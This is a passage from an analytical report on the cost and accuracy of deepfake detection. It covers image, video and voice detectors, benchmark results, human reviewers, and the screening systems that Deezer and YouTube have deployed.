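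Large multimodal models, which take in images and produce text, can also serve as detectors. Processing one input token takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to process 16 frames from a clip at 500 tokens per frame. That would take about 2.5 seconds on an H100 if the model runs as efficiently as the WAN2.1 video generator. Processing all 200 frames of an eight-second clip would take at least 31 seconds, and generating an explanation would take more time in either case. Such a model is therefore better suited to the second stage of a cascade than to screening every frame.

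### A detector that computes with light

In *Scalable, Energy-Efficient Optical-Neural Architecture for Multiplexed Deepfake Video Detection*, Ghapandar Kashani, Chen and Ozcan (2026) tried to reduce the energy per check by replacing part of the computation with optics. An ordinary small neural network first turns 12 frames of each video into a pattern. A programmable optical device displays the patterns for 15 videos side by side and imprints them on a beam of light. The light spreads through empty space and reaches two sensors for each video. The system labels a video fake if its "fake" sensor receives more light than its "real" one.

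In the laboratory, the system caught 99.86% of fakes at a false positive rate of 4.3%. The test used 210 face-swap and authentic videos that were excluded from training but came from the same collection as the training data. When the researchers fit 18 videos into one pass, light from neighboring videos interfered more and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.1%.

The optical part uses 1.4 to 4.1 millijoules (thousandths of a joule) per video, compared with 37.4 for a digital network that does the same job with similar accuracy. But in both cases a separate digital network prepares the patterns and uses another 178 millijoules, so the complete optical system uses only about 15% to 17% less energy. Ghapandar Kashani and colleagues also tried a smaller preparation network that uses 85 millijoules. It missed hardly any more fakes, but raised the false positive rate by roughly 11 percentage points.

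That would be a poor tradeoff for most platforms. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for checking a million videos costs less than 1 cent with either the optical or the fully digital system. At a false positive rate of 4.3%, a million authentic videos would produce about 43,000 false alarms, and reviewing them at 67 cents each would cost more than $28,000. Ghapandar Kashani and colleagues propose sending flagged videos to a more powerful detector first, which would reduce the cost of review. Optics could still be valuable for its speed, and it could also be valuable if engineers can move the preparation into the optical part.

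### Making and checking compared

The full MoDA detector takes 7.6 milliseconds per frame, so it checks the roughly 200 frames of an eight-second clip in 1.5 seconds. Making an eight-second clip at 720p takes about 525 GPU-seconds, according to Coignion and colleagues, or about 345 times as long as checking it. If a platform checks every upload and all uploads are this long, it uses more computing time than the attackers only if fewer than about 1 upload in 345 is fake.

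The 525 seconds are an estimate for an H100, but MoDA's time comes from a slower chip, the RTX 6000 Ada. If an H100 ran MoDA twice as fast, the break-even point would move to 1 in 690. Liu and colleagues built MoDA for whole-body fakes made from a photograph and a sequence of poses, so it might not work on this kind of clip.

Liu and colleagues' dataset allows a comparison on one type of card. They spent over 1,000 GPU-hours making 30,122 clips of 48 frames each, or about 120 seconds per clip, including failed and discarded clips. MoDA checks 48 frames in 0.37 seconds, so the ratio of generation time to checking time is about 330. The close agreement with 345 is partly luck, since the clips differ in length and resolution, but it makes a ratio in the hundreds more credible.

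The ratio changes with the length of the uploads, because authentic videos are often much longer than the fakes. Coignion and colleagues cite a random sample of YouTube videos that averaged 615 seconds, and a survey of TikTok posts that averaged 20.7 seconds. The table assumes 25 frames a second:

| Attacker makes | GPU-seconds to make | Defender checks | GPU-seconds to check | Break-even share of fakes |
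|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-second clip | 525 | 8-second upload | 1.5 | 1 in 345 |
| Average generated clip (6.5 seconds) | 125 | 6.5-second upload | 1.2 | 1 in 100 |
| 8-second clip | 525 | Average TikTok post | 3.9 | 1 in 130 |
| 8-second clip | 525 | Average YouTube upload | 117 | 1 in 4.5 |
| 8-second clip | 525 | Average YouTube upload, one frame per second | 4.7 | 1 in 110 |
| 8-second clip | 525 | 8-second upload, using DIRE | 30 | 1 in 17 |

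On a site with long videos, a defender who checks every frame will almost always use more compute than the attackers. YouTube reports over 20 million uploads a day. Checking every frame with MoDA would take about 27,000 cards running around the clock and cost $1.3 million a day at $2 per card-hour. Checking one frame per second would take about 1,100 cards and cost $52,000 a day. This could miss a short fake passage in a long authentic video, so how much a defender can save depends on how long the fakes last.

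A slower detector can reverse the comparison even for short clips. The multimodal model that reads 16 frames takes about 2.5 seconds, which puts the break-even point at 1 in 210. ZeroFake takes 35 seconds per image, so checking all 200 frames would take 7,000 seconds, 13 times as long as making the clip. No defender would check every frame this way, but checking one frame per second would still take 280 seconds, more than half the time the attacker spent.

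A defender who buys checks from a company also pays for its staff, retraining and profit. At an assumed price of 1 cent per clip, a million checks cost $10,000, about 12 times as much as running MoDA on rented chips. If the chip time for each fake costs $0.30, the defender spends more than the attackers when fewer than about 1 clip in 30 is fake. If it costs $1.20, the threshold is about 1 in 120.

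The gap is narrower for cloned voices. Cloning five seconds of speech live takes at most 1,500 joules, based on the upper limit given earlier. Pascu and colleagues' plug-in takes about four seconds on one processor core to check a recording, or roughly 40 joules if the core draws 10 watts. At those figures, the defender uses more energy than the attackers if fewer than about 1 recording in 40 is fake. If cloning took only a tenth of the upper limit, the break-even point would be 1 in 4.

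The electricity for either task costs less than a hundredth of a cent. If the plug-in's error rate were the same on telephone audio, a bank that used it on 10,000 genuine calls would wrongly flag about 840 of them. Spending two minutes reviewing each flagged call would cost $560 in total.

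## Controlled tests: how accurate detectors are for what they cost

Most image detectors cost a data center less than a hundredth of a cent per check. Their value to a defender depends on how well they work on current fakes and ordinary photographs. Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to this, because researchers often test a detector on images that closely resemble its training data.

### Twelve detectors on phone photographs

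Von Stryk and Keuper collected 935,399 web images with a smartphone listed in their metadata for LAION-Mobile, released in September 2026, after filtering out screenshots, drawings and other non-photographs. They ran their twelve detectors on a sample of 9,115. To measure detection as well as false alarms, they also used 10,000 images from a 2026 competition, 3,610 real and 6,390 generated. They used the published weights where these existed, and first checked on an older test set that their setup reproduced most of the published results.

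| Detector | AUC on modern images | Modern fakes caught at a 5% false positive rate | Phone photos flagged, threshold set on older GAN images | Phone photos flagged, threshold set on modern images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID-DINOv3 | 0.624 | 6.5% | 97.7% | 63.3% |
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 10.3% | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| RIGID | 0.596 | 8.4% | 97.9% | 58.2% |
| AEROBLADE | 0.587 | 6.8% | 94.6% | 51.5% |
| CLIP-RB | 0.517 | 6.2% | 6.1% | 42.9% |
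| IAPL | 0.505 | 13.5% | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| DIRE | 0.500 | 0.0% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 2.9% | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 0.457 | 8.1% | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| Tiny-LaDeDa | 0.431 | 3.2% | 38.4% | 62.8% |
| NPR | 0.420 | 3.4% | 46.6% | 60.2% |
| AIDE | 0.417 | 2.8% | 44.6% | 83.1% |

Guessing would catch 5% of fakes at a 5% false positive rate. Only the top five detectors had an AUC significantly above 0.5. The bottom five were significantly below it, so they tended to rank real pictures as more suspicious than fakes. DIRE, a reconstruction detector, was so slow that von Stryk and Keuper ran it on only 738 phone photographs. Its AUC was exactly 0.5, so it did no better than guessing despite the extra computing.

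IAPL caught the most fakes at low false positive rates. It caught 13.5% of them at a false positive rate of 5%, and 3.8% at a rate of 1%. In the earlier example of a million uploads, a detector that caught 90% of fakes at a false positive rate of 1% cost about $8 per fake caught. With IAPL, the platform would catch 38 of the 1,000 fakes and still review almost 10,000 authentic images, so each fake caught would cost about $176.

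### How the threshold changes the false alarms

Both thresholds in the table come from the same rule, which balances misses against false alarms on a reference set. Suppose a detector scores older GAN images near 0.9 and photographs near 0.1. The rule puts the threshold between the two, and hardly any photographs exceed it. If modern fakes also score about 0.1, that threshold misses nearly all of them. Balancing the two errors on modern images lowers the threshold to about 0.1, in the middle of the photographs' scores, so the detector flags a large share of photographs as fake.

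UnivFD's older and newer thresholds lay at opposite ends of its score range, and the older one caught almost no modern fakes. With the older threshold, five detectors flagged at most 11% of phone photographs as fake, which made them look usable. With the newer one, they flagged between 17% and 91%.

The high rates result partly from the low AUCs. A detector that guesses must flag half of everything to make both kinds of error equally often. If UnivFD's scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC of 0.600 implies that the newer threshold flags about 43% of the competition's real pictures. That is slightly more than the 39% of phone photographs it flagged, so phone photographs were no harder for UnivFD than other pictures. IAPL and Effort flagged about 90% of the phone photographs, where an AUC near 0.5 would suggest about half, so something about these photographs does seem to make those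 two detectors more likely to flag them.

Von Stryk and Keuper's results may not apply to current phones. Among images from phones with a known release date, only 0.03% came from models released in 2021 or later, and the most common model was the iPhone 6. Newer phones use neural networks to merge exposures and remove noise, which could leave traces like those a generator leaves. In this collection, however, heavier processing was associated with more false alarms for only two of the twelve detectors, and with fewer for four.

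The test also included no commercial products, and nobody retrained the detectors on modern images. A company that maintains its detector would do so.

### What retraining achieves

The modern images came from a competition that shows what retraining can do. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, whose organizers made 185,750 images with 42 generators. They gave participants training images from 20 open generators, and kept most of the best open ones and the commercial ones for validation and testing. They distorted half of the test images with up to five operations, such as compression, blur and noise.

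The table shows the two leading teams and one that trained only on the organizers' images. The true positive rates are calculated from the AUCs on the assumption that scores follow bell curves of equal width:

| Team | AUC, undistorted | AUC, distorted | Fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate, undistorted | Same, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | 0.997 | 0.972 | 95% | 65% |
| Ant International | 0.997 | 0.972 | 94% | 65% |
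| Reagvis Labs | 0.945 | 0.860 | 47% | 21% |

Von Stryk and Keuper's twelve detectors probably had an easier test than these teams. The file that Von Stryk and Keuper sampled contains 17,982 real pictures, but the organizers set aside only about 9,000 for validation and testing combined. Most of the file must therefore be training data, whose fakes came from the open generators. Even so, the best of the twelve reached only 0.624. The current images therefore differ detectably from photographs, and the published detectors were out of date.

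The leaders' scores don't show how well a detector handles unfamiliar generators, because the leaders added to their training data. MICV added images from commercial services, and Ant International added images it had generated with newer open models, including at least one that the organizers had held back. Reagvis Labs' result is a better guide. With an AUC of 0.945, its detector would still miss about half of the undistorted fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. Unfamiliar generators may not explain all of its shortfall, since Ant International also used much larger networks.

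The computing for retraining was cheap. MICV used 32 A100 chips for about eight hours, which would cost about $512 at $2 per chip-hour. Collecting millions of training images, some from paid services, probably cost more.

Ant International's detector is expensive to run compared with other detectors. Its two networks have 14 billion parameters between them and check 2.21 images per second on an A100. A million checks cost about $250, roughly 60 times as much as with Sonoda and Srinivasan's detector. On undistorted images, savings on reviews could cover this cost. If set to catch 90% of fakes, Ant International's detector would have a false positive rate of about 0.4%, under the same assumption about scores. Compared with a rate of 1%, this would spare the platform about 5,800 reviews per million uploads, worth almost $3,900.

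On distorted images, the same detector would wrongly flag almost 8% of real images if set to catch 90% of fakes, and the reviews would cost more than $50,000. AUC drops only from 0.997 to 0.972, but false alarms increase by a factor of about 18. These estimates rely on bell curves, which are only a rough guide at such low error rates, so a platform should measure the false positive rate on its own compressed and resized uploads.

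*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), from Ant Group's GuangJian Team, describes another retrained detector. It correctly identified 68 of 71 images (95.8%) from GPT-Image-2, a recent OpenAI generator, while several older detectors scored below 51%. This test set is small, and because it contains only fakes, a program that flagged every image would have scored 100%. On one collection of images from the internet, the detector's accuracy was only 65.7%.

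### Videos without a seam

Published video detectors also lose accuracy on newer fakes. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 fakes matching 271 real five-second clips of people speaking in public. They tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.756 and 0.943 on a newer collection of face swaps and talking faces, but between 0.440 and 0.697 on the fully generated clips.

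An earlier benchmark, Deepfake-Eval-2024, had already found that academic test collections no longer represented the deepfakes circulating on social media.

Clips from commercial generators were harder to detect than clips from open ones. Two detectors that examine motion had AUCs of 0.574 and 0.705 on clips from open generators, but 0.345 and 0.483 on clips from commercial ones. A company that trains its detector only on clips from open generators could therefore overestimate the detector's accuracy.

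Many of these detectors may have learned to look for something that the new clips lack. In a face swap, a program pastes a synthetic face into a real frame by mixing the two pictures:

pixel = *m* × new face + (1 − *m*) × original frame

The weight *m* is 1 inside the face, 0 outside it and often between 0 and 1 along the edge, which can leave a faint seam. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026), Yermakov, Cech and colleagues argue that leading detectors mainly search for this seam. They blended real faces with slightly altered copies of themselves, without using AI. Two detectors not trained on such images distinguished them from untouched ones with average AUCs above 0.97. One also detected faces that the researchers had merely brightened by 10% and pasted back with a sharp edge.

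A generator that creates the whole scene leaves no seam. Of the nine detectors tested on Shykula and colleagues' generated clips, the one that responded to the brightened faces had the highest AUC, but it was only 0.697. The brightening test also suggests a source of false alarms, since people retouch genuine portraits in similar ways.

Few published tests include commercial detectors. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors from universities, government and industry on political deepfakes that people had shared on social platforms. Most of the detectors generalized poorly to this material. People who buy a detector instead of downloading one therefore still need to test it on their own uploads.

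### Whether more training data solves the problem

If detectors fail because their training data are old or narrow, the obvious remedy is to collect more. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection*, assembled ScaleDF, a collection of 5.8 million real face images from 51 datasets and 8.8 million fakes made with 102 methods. They found that detection error falls as a power law when the number of real datasets or deepfake methods grows:

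error ≈ *A* × *n*^(−*α*)

Here *n* is the number of methods or datasets, and *A* and *α* are constants. Every doubling of *n* removes the same proportion of the remaining error. If each doubling removed a fifth, halving the error would take slightly more than three doublings, or almost nine times as many methods. A defender who started with 102 methods would need nearly 900. A power law makes progress predictable, but each further halving of the error takes several times as many additional methods or datasets as the last.

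Yermakov and colleagues trained their detector, BlenD, without collecting any deepfakes, using 25,000 real faces from ScaleDF and blended copies of those faces. On 15 collections of face forgeries released between 2019 and 2025, it had the best average AUC of the detectors they compared. An ensemble of detectors that look for blending seams and others that rely less on seams reached 0.940. They also trained a network on the deepfakes in one recent collection, and its average AUC on other collections was 0.676. When they replaced those deepfakes with blended copies of the same collection's real faces, the average rose to 0.900.

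This is a very cheap way to keep up with new face-swapping tools because the defender doesn't need examples from each one. It works only when attackers paste faces into real frames. To detect fully generated video as well, the defender needs a separate detector and has to pay for examples from the video generators.

Adding data can even reduce accuracy. When the GuangJian Team added about 14 million samples from ScaleDF to its 2.3 million face forgery samples, the average AUC on public deepfake benchmarks fell by about 4.9%. *Venus-DeFakerOne* suggests redundancy, a shift in the kind of data, or imbalance as possible causes. Imbalance is plausible because the new samples outnumbered the old ones by about six to one.

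This result doesn't contradict the power law, because Wang and colleagues varied the number of methods and datasets, whereas the GuangJian Team added one huge block of data to an already varied collection. The team's detector rose from 76.8% to 91.8% average accuracy on a benchmark of faces, documents, edited photographs and fully generated images when its whole training set grew from 2 million to 12.5 million samples and became better balanced across those four categories. Size and balance changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A company that buys training data in bulk should still budget for testing different mixtures.

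In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) separated the effect of variety in the training data from the effect of volume. They varied the number of sources (collections of genuine speech) and the number of generators, then tested the detectors on ten other datasets. For a fixed amount of data, using more sources and generators helped much more than using more data from each. Detectors trained on an eighth of the data from each of eight sources consistently beat detectors trained on all the data from one source. In the generator experiment, the best results came from training on only 2,500 samples from each of 16 generators.

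Training on speech from more sources lowered the equal error rate, which is calculated at each detector's own threshold, but sometimes reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Training on fakes from more generators improved accuracy at the fixed threshold but affected the equal error rate less consistently. Huang and colleagues suggest that varied real speech teaches the detector what genuine recordings have in common, while varied fakes teach it to give fakes confidently high scores.

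The difference matters for the threshold problem in LAION-Mobile. A bank that regularly collects labelled calls can reset its threshold, and would gain most from more varied genuine speech. If a phone app has to keep the same threshold for a year, its developer has more reason to pay for samples from many generators.

Most of a large training collection is also unnecessary if the rest is varied. Huang and colleagues combined twelve datasets into a collection of 6,400 hours of speech. Training on all of it gave an average equal error rate of 3.29%. When they kept at most 500 fakes from each combination of source and generator, with real speech in proportion, about 200 hours remained and the error fell to 2.77%. Training on 40 hours gave 3.43%. The lowest error in this comparison, 2.34%, came from using the whole collection but sampling the smaller groups more often.

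If 2,500 samples are enough for each new generator, the computing to produce them is affordable. For images and video, that number is only an assumption:

| 2,500 samples from a new generator | Time per sample | Computing time | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second voice recordings, generated no slower than they play | up to 5 s | up to 3.5 hours | up to $7 |
| Large, detailed images from Qwen-Image | 32 s | 22 hours | $44 |
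| Five-second videos | 974 s | 677 hours | $1,350 |

The video time is an average for the three open generators in Shykula and colleagues' test, which took about 440 GPU-hours to make 1,626 clips. The defender pays about as much per clip as an attacker would, but has to make thousands of clips before the detector catches anything. This is a small expense for a platform that checks millions of videos, but it gives a small firm a reason to buy a detector from a company that spreads the cost over many customers.

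### One team on both sides

One team entered both sides of an audio competition and built its detector and its generator with the same single A100 GPU. The detector scored 0.952 and the generator 0.430, a gap that *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (August 2026) interprets as a structural advantage for the defender.

The scoring rules don't support this interpretation. The detector's score is a weighted average of its accuracy on four groups of recordings. The generator's score is its audio quality multiplied by its rate of evading other detectors:

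0.719 × (0.7 × 0.614 + 0.3 × 0.562) = 0.430

Even a generator that evaded every detector would have scored only 0.719 with this audio quality. The fakes evaded the participants' detectors 61% of the time and the organizers' detectors 56% of the time. One detector caught every participant's fakes, but the average detector missed more than half of those from the winning generator. The results therefore show large differences between detectors rather than a general advantage for either side.

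The team argues that the gap exists because a defender needs only one of several networks to detect a fake, while the attacker has to get past all of them. But the submitted detector averages the scores of four networks, so detection by one network may not be enough to flag a recording. A detector that flagged a recording whenever any network did would also have the false alarms of all four.

The contest's design also contributed to the perfect score on participants' fakes. The team expected most of the 11,520 test files to be fake, so it ranked them and labelled only the 960 least suspicious as real. It also labelled a file as fake if its sampling rate differed from that of the reference recordings, which depends more on how competitors saved their files than on the voices in them. A bank can't use either shortcut, since almost all of its calls are genuine.

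The detector flagged 11.25% of one set of real recordings as fake. At that rate, on a telephone line where one call in 100 was fake, only about 8% of its flags would be correct, even if it caught every fake.

The study shows that a useful detector can be cheap to build. The team trained simple classifiers on top of four existing speech networks, using 480 real recordings and 2,400 fakes it made itself. The classifiers could detect speech from competitors' undisclosed generators, at least when all the fakes imitated 16 speakers whose real voices the team had on file. A bank with recordings of its customers is in a similar position, but someone who gets a voicemail from a stranger has no real recordings for reference.

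### How well people do

The cost estimates for review assumed that people always give the right answer. In Shykula and colleagues' test, people recognized 52.6% of the generated clips as fake and 76.0% of the real ones as real. They did better than guessing, although the researchers call the first figure near chance. People who were only guessing would have flagged real and generated clips equally often, but these viewers flagged only 24% of the real ones. They watched five seconds without sound, whereas a professional reviewer could also consider the audio, the account and its history.

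Reviewers' errors still raise the cost of each fake caught. In the example of a million uploads, the detector sends 900 fakes and 9,990 authentic items to reviewers. If the reviewers did as well on these items as Shykula and colleagues' viewers, they would confirm 473 of the fakes and wrongly uphold the flags on about 2,400 authentic items. Five of every six uploads the platform removed would then be authentic. The review bill would stay the same while fewer fakes were caught, so the cost per fake caught would rise from $8 to about $15.

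Training can improve these results. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 524 people judged face images before and after a short lesson. Each person saw fakes from only one of five generators. Half of the images they judged one at a time were real. The general lesson, a five-minute video with ten practice questions, covered flaws typical of all five generators. The specific lesson was shorter and covered only the generator whose images the person would see.

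| Generator | Accuracy before and after the general lesson | Accuracy before and after the specific lesson |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5's image generator (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

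Images from newer generators were not harder for people to detect. Guo and colleagues explain that the two newest generators often make faces look too polished, which people notice without training, whereas the flaws in StyleGAN images are small and local. The choice of real photographs may also have contributed, because they came from a collection that StyleGAN's developers used for training. StyleGAN's output therefore imitates that kind of picture.

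The experiment had no group that took both tests without a lesson, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Practice doesn't explain why the specific lesson worked better than the general one for the two newest generators, since both groups took the same tests.

The general lesson also made people more suspicious of real photographs, and their accuracy on these fell significantly in the groups that saw fakes from StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. For a platform's reviewers, this side effect could outweigh the benefit, because 92% of the items the detector flags in the example are authentic. The specific lesson caused no significant drop, but a reviewer usually doesn't know which generator made a suspicious image and would have to learn the signs of several. Guo and colleagues did not test people who had taken several specific lessons on a mixture of fakes.

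The improvement appears to last. Five months later, 342 of the participants repeated the second test, and accuracy had not fallen significantly for any combination of generator, lesson and test format. Average changes ranged from a loss of 7.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.4. Small declines could have gone undetected in groups of this size, and the people who returned may have been more interested than those who didn't.

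If a specific lesson takes five minutes, teaching it to the 45 reviewers in the example costs about $75 in wages, or 1% of what the platform pays them for a day of reviews. Someone also has to prepare the lesson by studying the new generator's images and finding flaws that people can see.

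## Deployed systems: platforms that screen or label uploads

The detectors that failed on modern photographs had to recognize the output of any generator. Platforms that screen every upload tend to pick an easier task. Deezer, a French music streaming service, looks for fully AI-generated songs and concentrates on the generators that produce most of them. YouTube searches for the faces and voices of people who have enrolled.

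### Deezer

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of its deliveries, according to the company press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Their share of deliveries rose from 28% in September 2025 to over 44% in June 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

Between January 2025 and August 2026, Deezer flagged more than 42 million AI-generated tracks. Deezer (2026) puts the 2025 total at 13.4 million, which leaves about 118,000 a day for the first eight months of 2026. That is more than the company says it receives each day, so the count may include older tracks already in its catalog.

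These tracks draw 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In this kind of fraud, automated accounts play the tracks and the uploader collects the royalties. If 85% of the plays are fake, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Cheap generation probably helps fraudsters by letting them spread the plays over thousands of tracks so that none stands out.

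Listeners can't do the screening themselves. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. If they had to label each song, one in eight would have passed by guessing at random, so many of them must have mistaken AI songs for human ones.

Deezer has published a method for detecting AI-generated music, which *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests. Many music generators build a compressed version of the sound and then expand it with deconvolution layers, which fill in new values at regular intervals. This leaves faint, evenly spaced peaks in the frequency spectrum. The positions of the peaks depend on the design of the network, not on the song or the training data. Deezer's method uses a simple formula that multiplies each measurement of the spectrum by a weight and adds up the results. The formula has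 about 4,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 88 million in the largest network in the benchmark.

The computing cost is therefore negligible. Even if each check took a full second on a rented GPU, screening a day's 180,000 tracks would take 50 GPU-hours and cost $100.

### Why Deezer can tolerate false alarms

Deezer estimates that its detector misses 0.2% of AI-generated tracks. Schmahl, writing for the music technology site Gearnews, adds that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 genuine recordings. The table shows what different false positive rates would mean on a day with 90,000 AI-generated and 90,000 authentic tracks:

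| False positive rate | Authentic tracks flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 900 | 1% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4.8% |

In the earlier example of a million uploads, a false positive rate of 1% made 92% of the flags wrong. Here the same rate makes 1% of the flags wrong, because half of the tracks are AI-generated, compared with one in 1,000 uploads in that example.

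The penalty is also mild. Deezer labels a flagged track and automatically removes it from recommendations and editorial playlists, but anyone can still play it. Deezer withholds royalties only for streams it identifies as fraudulent, and does so for manipulated streams of any kind. A musician whose song Deezer wrongly labels would still earn royalties from genuine plays, but would lose the new listeners that recommendations bring, and perhaps some reputation.

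Because mistakes are rare and do limited harm, Deezer can act on flags without paying people to confirm each one. Spending two minutes on each of 90,000 flags a day would take 3,000 hours and cost $60,000, or 600 times the generous estimate of the computing bill. Mistakes will do somewhat more harm when Deezer introduces a switch, planned for the end of 2026, that lets users hide AI-generated music from their search results.

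Mild penalties do little to deter uploads. Distributors typically send a track to many streaming services at once, so an uploader Deezer catches may still make money elsewhere.

### Outside tests of Deezer's method

Two published tests examine Deezer's public research method. One of them, *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026), notes that Deezer uses a different detector on its service.

Liu, Meerza and colleagues trained the method on music from ten generators. It then missed 2.8% of AI-generated tracks and wrongly flagged 2.0% of human ones. They also repeated the training ten times, leaving out a different generator each time. The table shows some of the results:

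| Generator | Tracks missed after training on it | Tracks missed when left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Suno | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| MusicGen | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Udio | 3.6% | 61.3% |
| Stable Audio Open | 1.8% | 92.7% |
| Riffusion | 3.6% | 96.6% |
| Lyria RealTime | 15.6% | 97.3% |

The likely reason is that a generator with a different design leaves its peaks in different places, which the formula wasn't trained to check. This is a smaller problem for Deezer than for a platform that screens photographs, because Deezer can cover much of the market with examples from a few popular services. Deezer also says in its press releases that it can extend detection to almost any similar generator once it has examples of the output.

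An uploader can also alter the track. When Liu, Meerza and colleagues raised or lowered the pitch by one or two semitones and changed the speed by 10%, the method missed 93.6% of AI-generated tracks. A fraudster can easily make these changes, and their effect on the sound doesn't matter if automated accounts play the track. Training on altered copies might restore some of the accuracy, but the benchmark did not test that.

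The method did better on unfamiliar human music. It wrongly flagged 5.6% of 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010. One neural network that had been almost perfect on the main test flagged 72% of them. Liu, Meerza and colleagues suggest that Deezer's method may have flagged so few partly because it generally tends to classify tracks as human.

Oh's results are similar. The method caught 62.4% of AI-generated tracks at a false positive rate of 7.2%. It caught 96.8% of a set of Suno tracks but only 33.2% of a mixed collection from several generators. It flagged 2% of the Free Music Archive tracks and 21% of a small group of human recordings that Oh chose from the web to be difficult. Oh's own detector came first in the comparison, so the ranking isn't neutral, but in both tests the method worked well on Suno and failed on some other generators.

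A false positive rate of 2% to 7% would mean that Deezer wrongly labels between 1,800 and 6,300 authentic tracks a day, but another of the company's figures suggests that its production detector does better. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists. If each of them brought 100 authentic songs and errors were independent, a false positive rate of 2% would have flagged at least one authentic song for 87% of them. The true rate for these songs must therefore be below about 0.8%, or below 0.1% if people brought 1,000 songs each. Playlists contain mostly popular music, though, and the rate could be higher for obscure recordings.

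### The same kind of detector with harsher penalties

Other music companies block what they detect. Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore, announced in April 2026 that it would block music made with unlicensed generators, even if AI made only part of it. That month TuneCore questioned whether the American metal band Zao had used AI on a new record. The band published its recording sessions to prove that it hadn't, and at first could not reach a person who could explain the decision, according to 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese article on musicians suspected of using AI. TuneCore also flagged a song by the Jamaican singer Papa Michigan, who responded by showing the studio and the musicians, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026).

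Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, reports that electronic music, including tracks from the 1980s, gets the most false alarms because drum machines, sequencers and altered vocals set off the detectors. She names the tools SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud, but not Deezer. That may be because musicians are more likely to notice and protest a blocked release than a missing recommendation.

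*IncrementDET* (2026) describes a detector that developers can extend to new generators one at a time. At a target false positive rate of 1%, it catches 90.8% of tracks from the twelve generators it covers. Suppose a distributor screens 10,000 authentic tracks a day and blocks the 100 that a detector with that false positive rate would flag. If every musician appeals and a reviewer earning $20 an hour spends half an hour checking the session files for each track, the reviews cost $1,000 a day. The musicians also spend time on the appeals, and some may miss a release date. *IncrementDET* recommends that platforms look for further evidence before acting against a musician.

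It also identifies maintenance work that will probably increase. A detector needs examples of recent human music, but recent collections are the most likely to contain unlabeled AI-generated tracks. Someone has to find and remove these tracks, or the detector will learn to classify them as human.

### YouTube's search for enrolled faces

YouTube's likeness detection checks whether an upload shows a particular person. To enroll, a person consents to a biometric search, submits a government photo ID and records a short selfie video (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). YouTube converts the video into a template, a mathematical description of the face, and scans each new upload once for matches, but it doesn't scan older videos. After a pilot with celebrities and well-known creators, YouTube opened the tool to all creators aged 18 and over in May 2026, though not in every country.

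Matching a face is easier than detecting a fake because a new generator doesn't change the task. An attacker can often remove a generator's traces without making the fake less convincing, but the fake still has to look like its target. Filters and unusual angles may confuse face-matching software, however.

Matching also takes little computation. If a template has 512 numbers, comparing a face with a million templates takes about a billion FLOPs, which an H100 can do in a few millionths of a second. Finding the faces in each video and converting them to numbers takes far more computation.

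False matches are the larger problem. With 20 million uploads a day and one face in each, a false match rate of one in a million would send every enrolled person 20 wrong matches a day. Reducing this to one every five days would require a rate of one in 100 million. YouTube can shorten the queue by showing only videos in which the face seems altered, but then it has to detect fakes, which is harder than matching faces. In September 2026, it added voice matching to make the matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*).

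The enrolled person or a manager reviews the matches. This shifts the work of review from YouTube to the people it protects, but they are better reviewers because they usually know whether they said or did what the video shows. They can request removal or leave the video up. YouTube then decides on each request and may keep a video that is parody or satire.

The tool doesn't protect people who haven't enrolled, and it doesn't catch fakes that show an invented person or event. *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that TikTok began a similar trial in July 2026.

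### Blocked videos and disputes

Since August 2026, a likeness claim can block a video completely. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, lists the grounds on which an uploader can object:

| Ground for dispute | What a reviewer has to settle |
|---|---|
| The person gave explicit consent | Whether the permission is genuine |
| The video is parody, satire or in the public interest | The purpose of the video |
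| The video is not altered or made with AI | Whether the footage is authentic |
| The person doesn't appear in it | Whether the face or voice matches |

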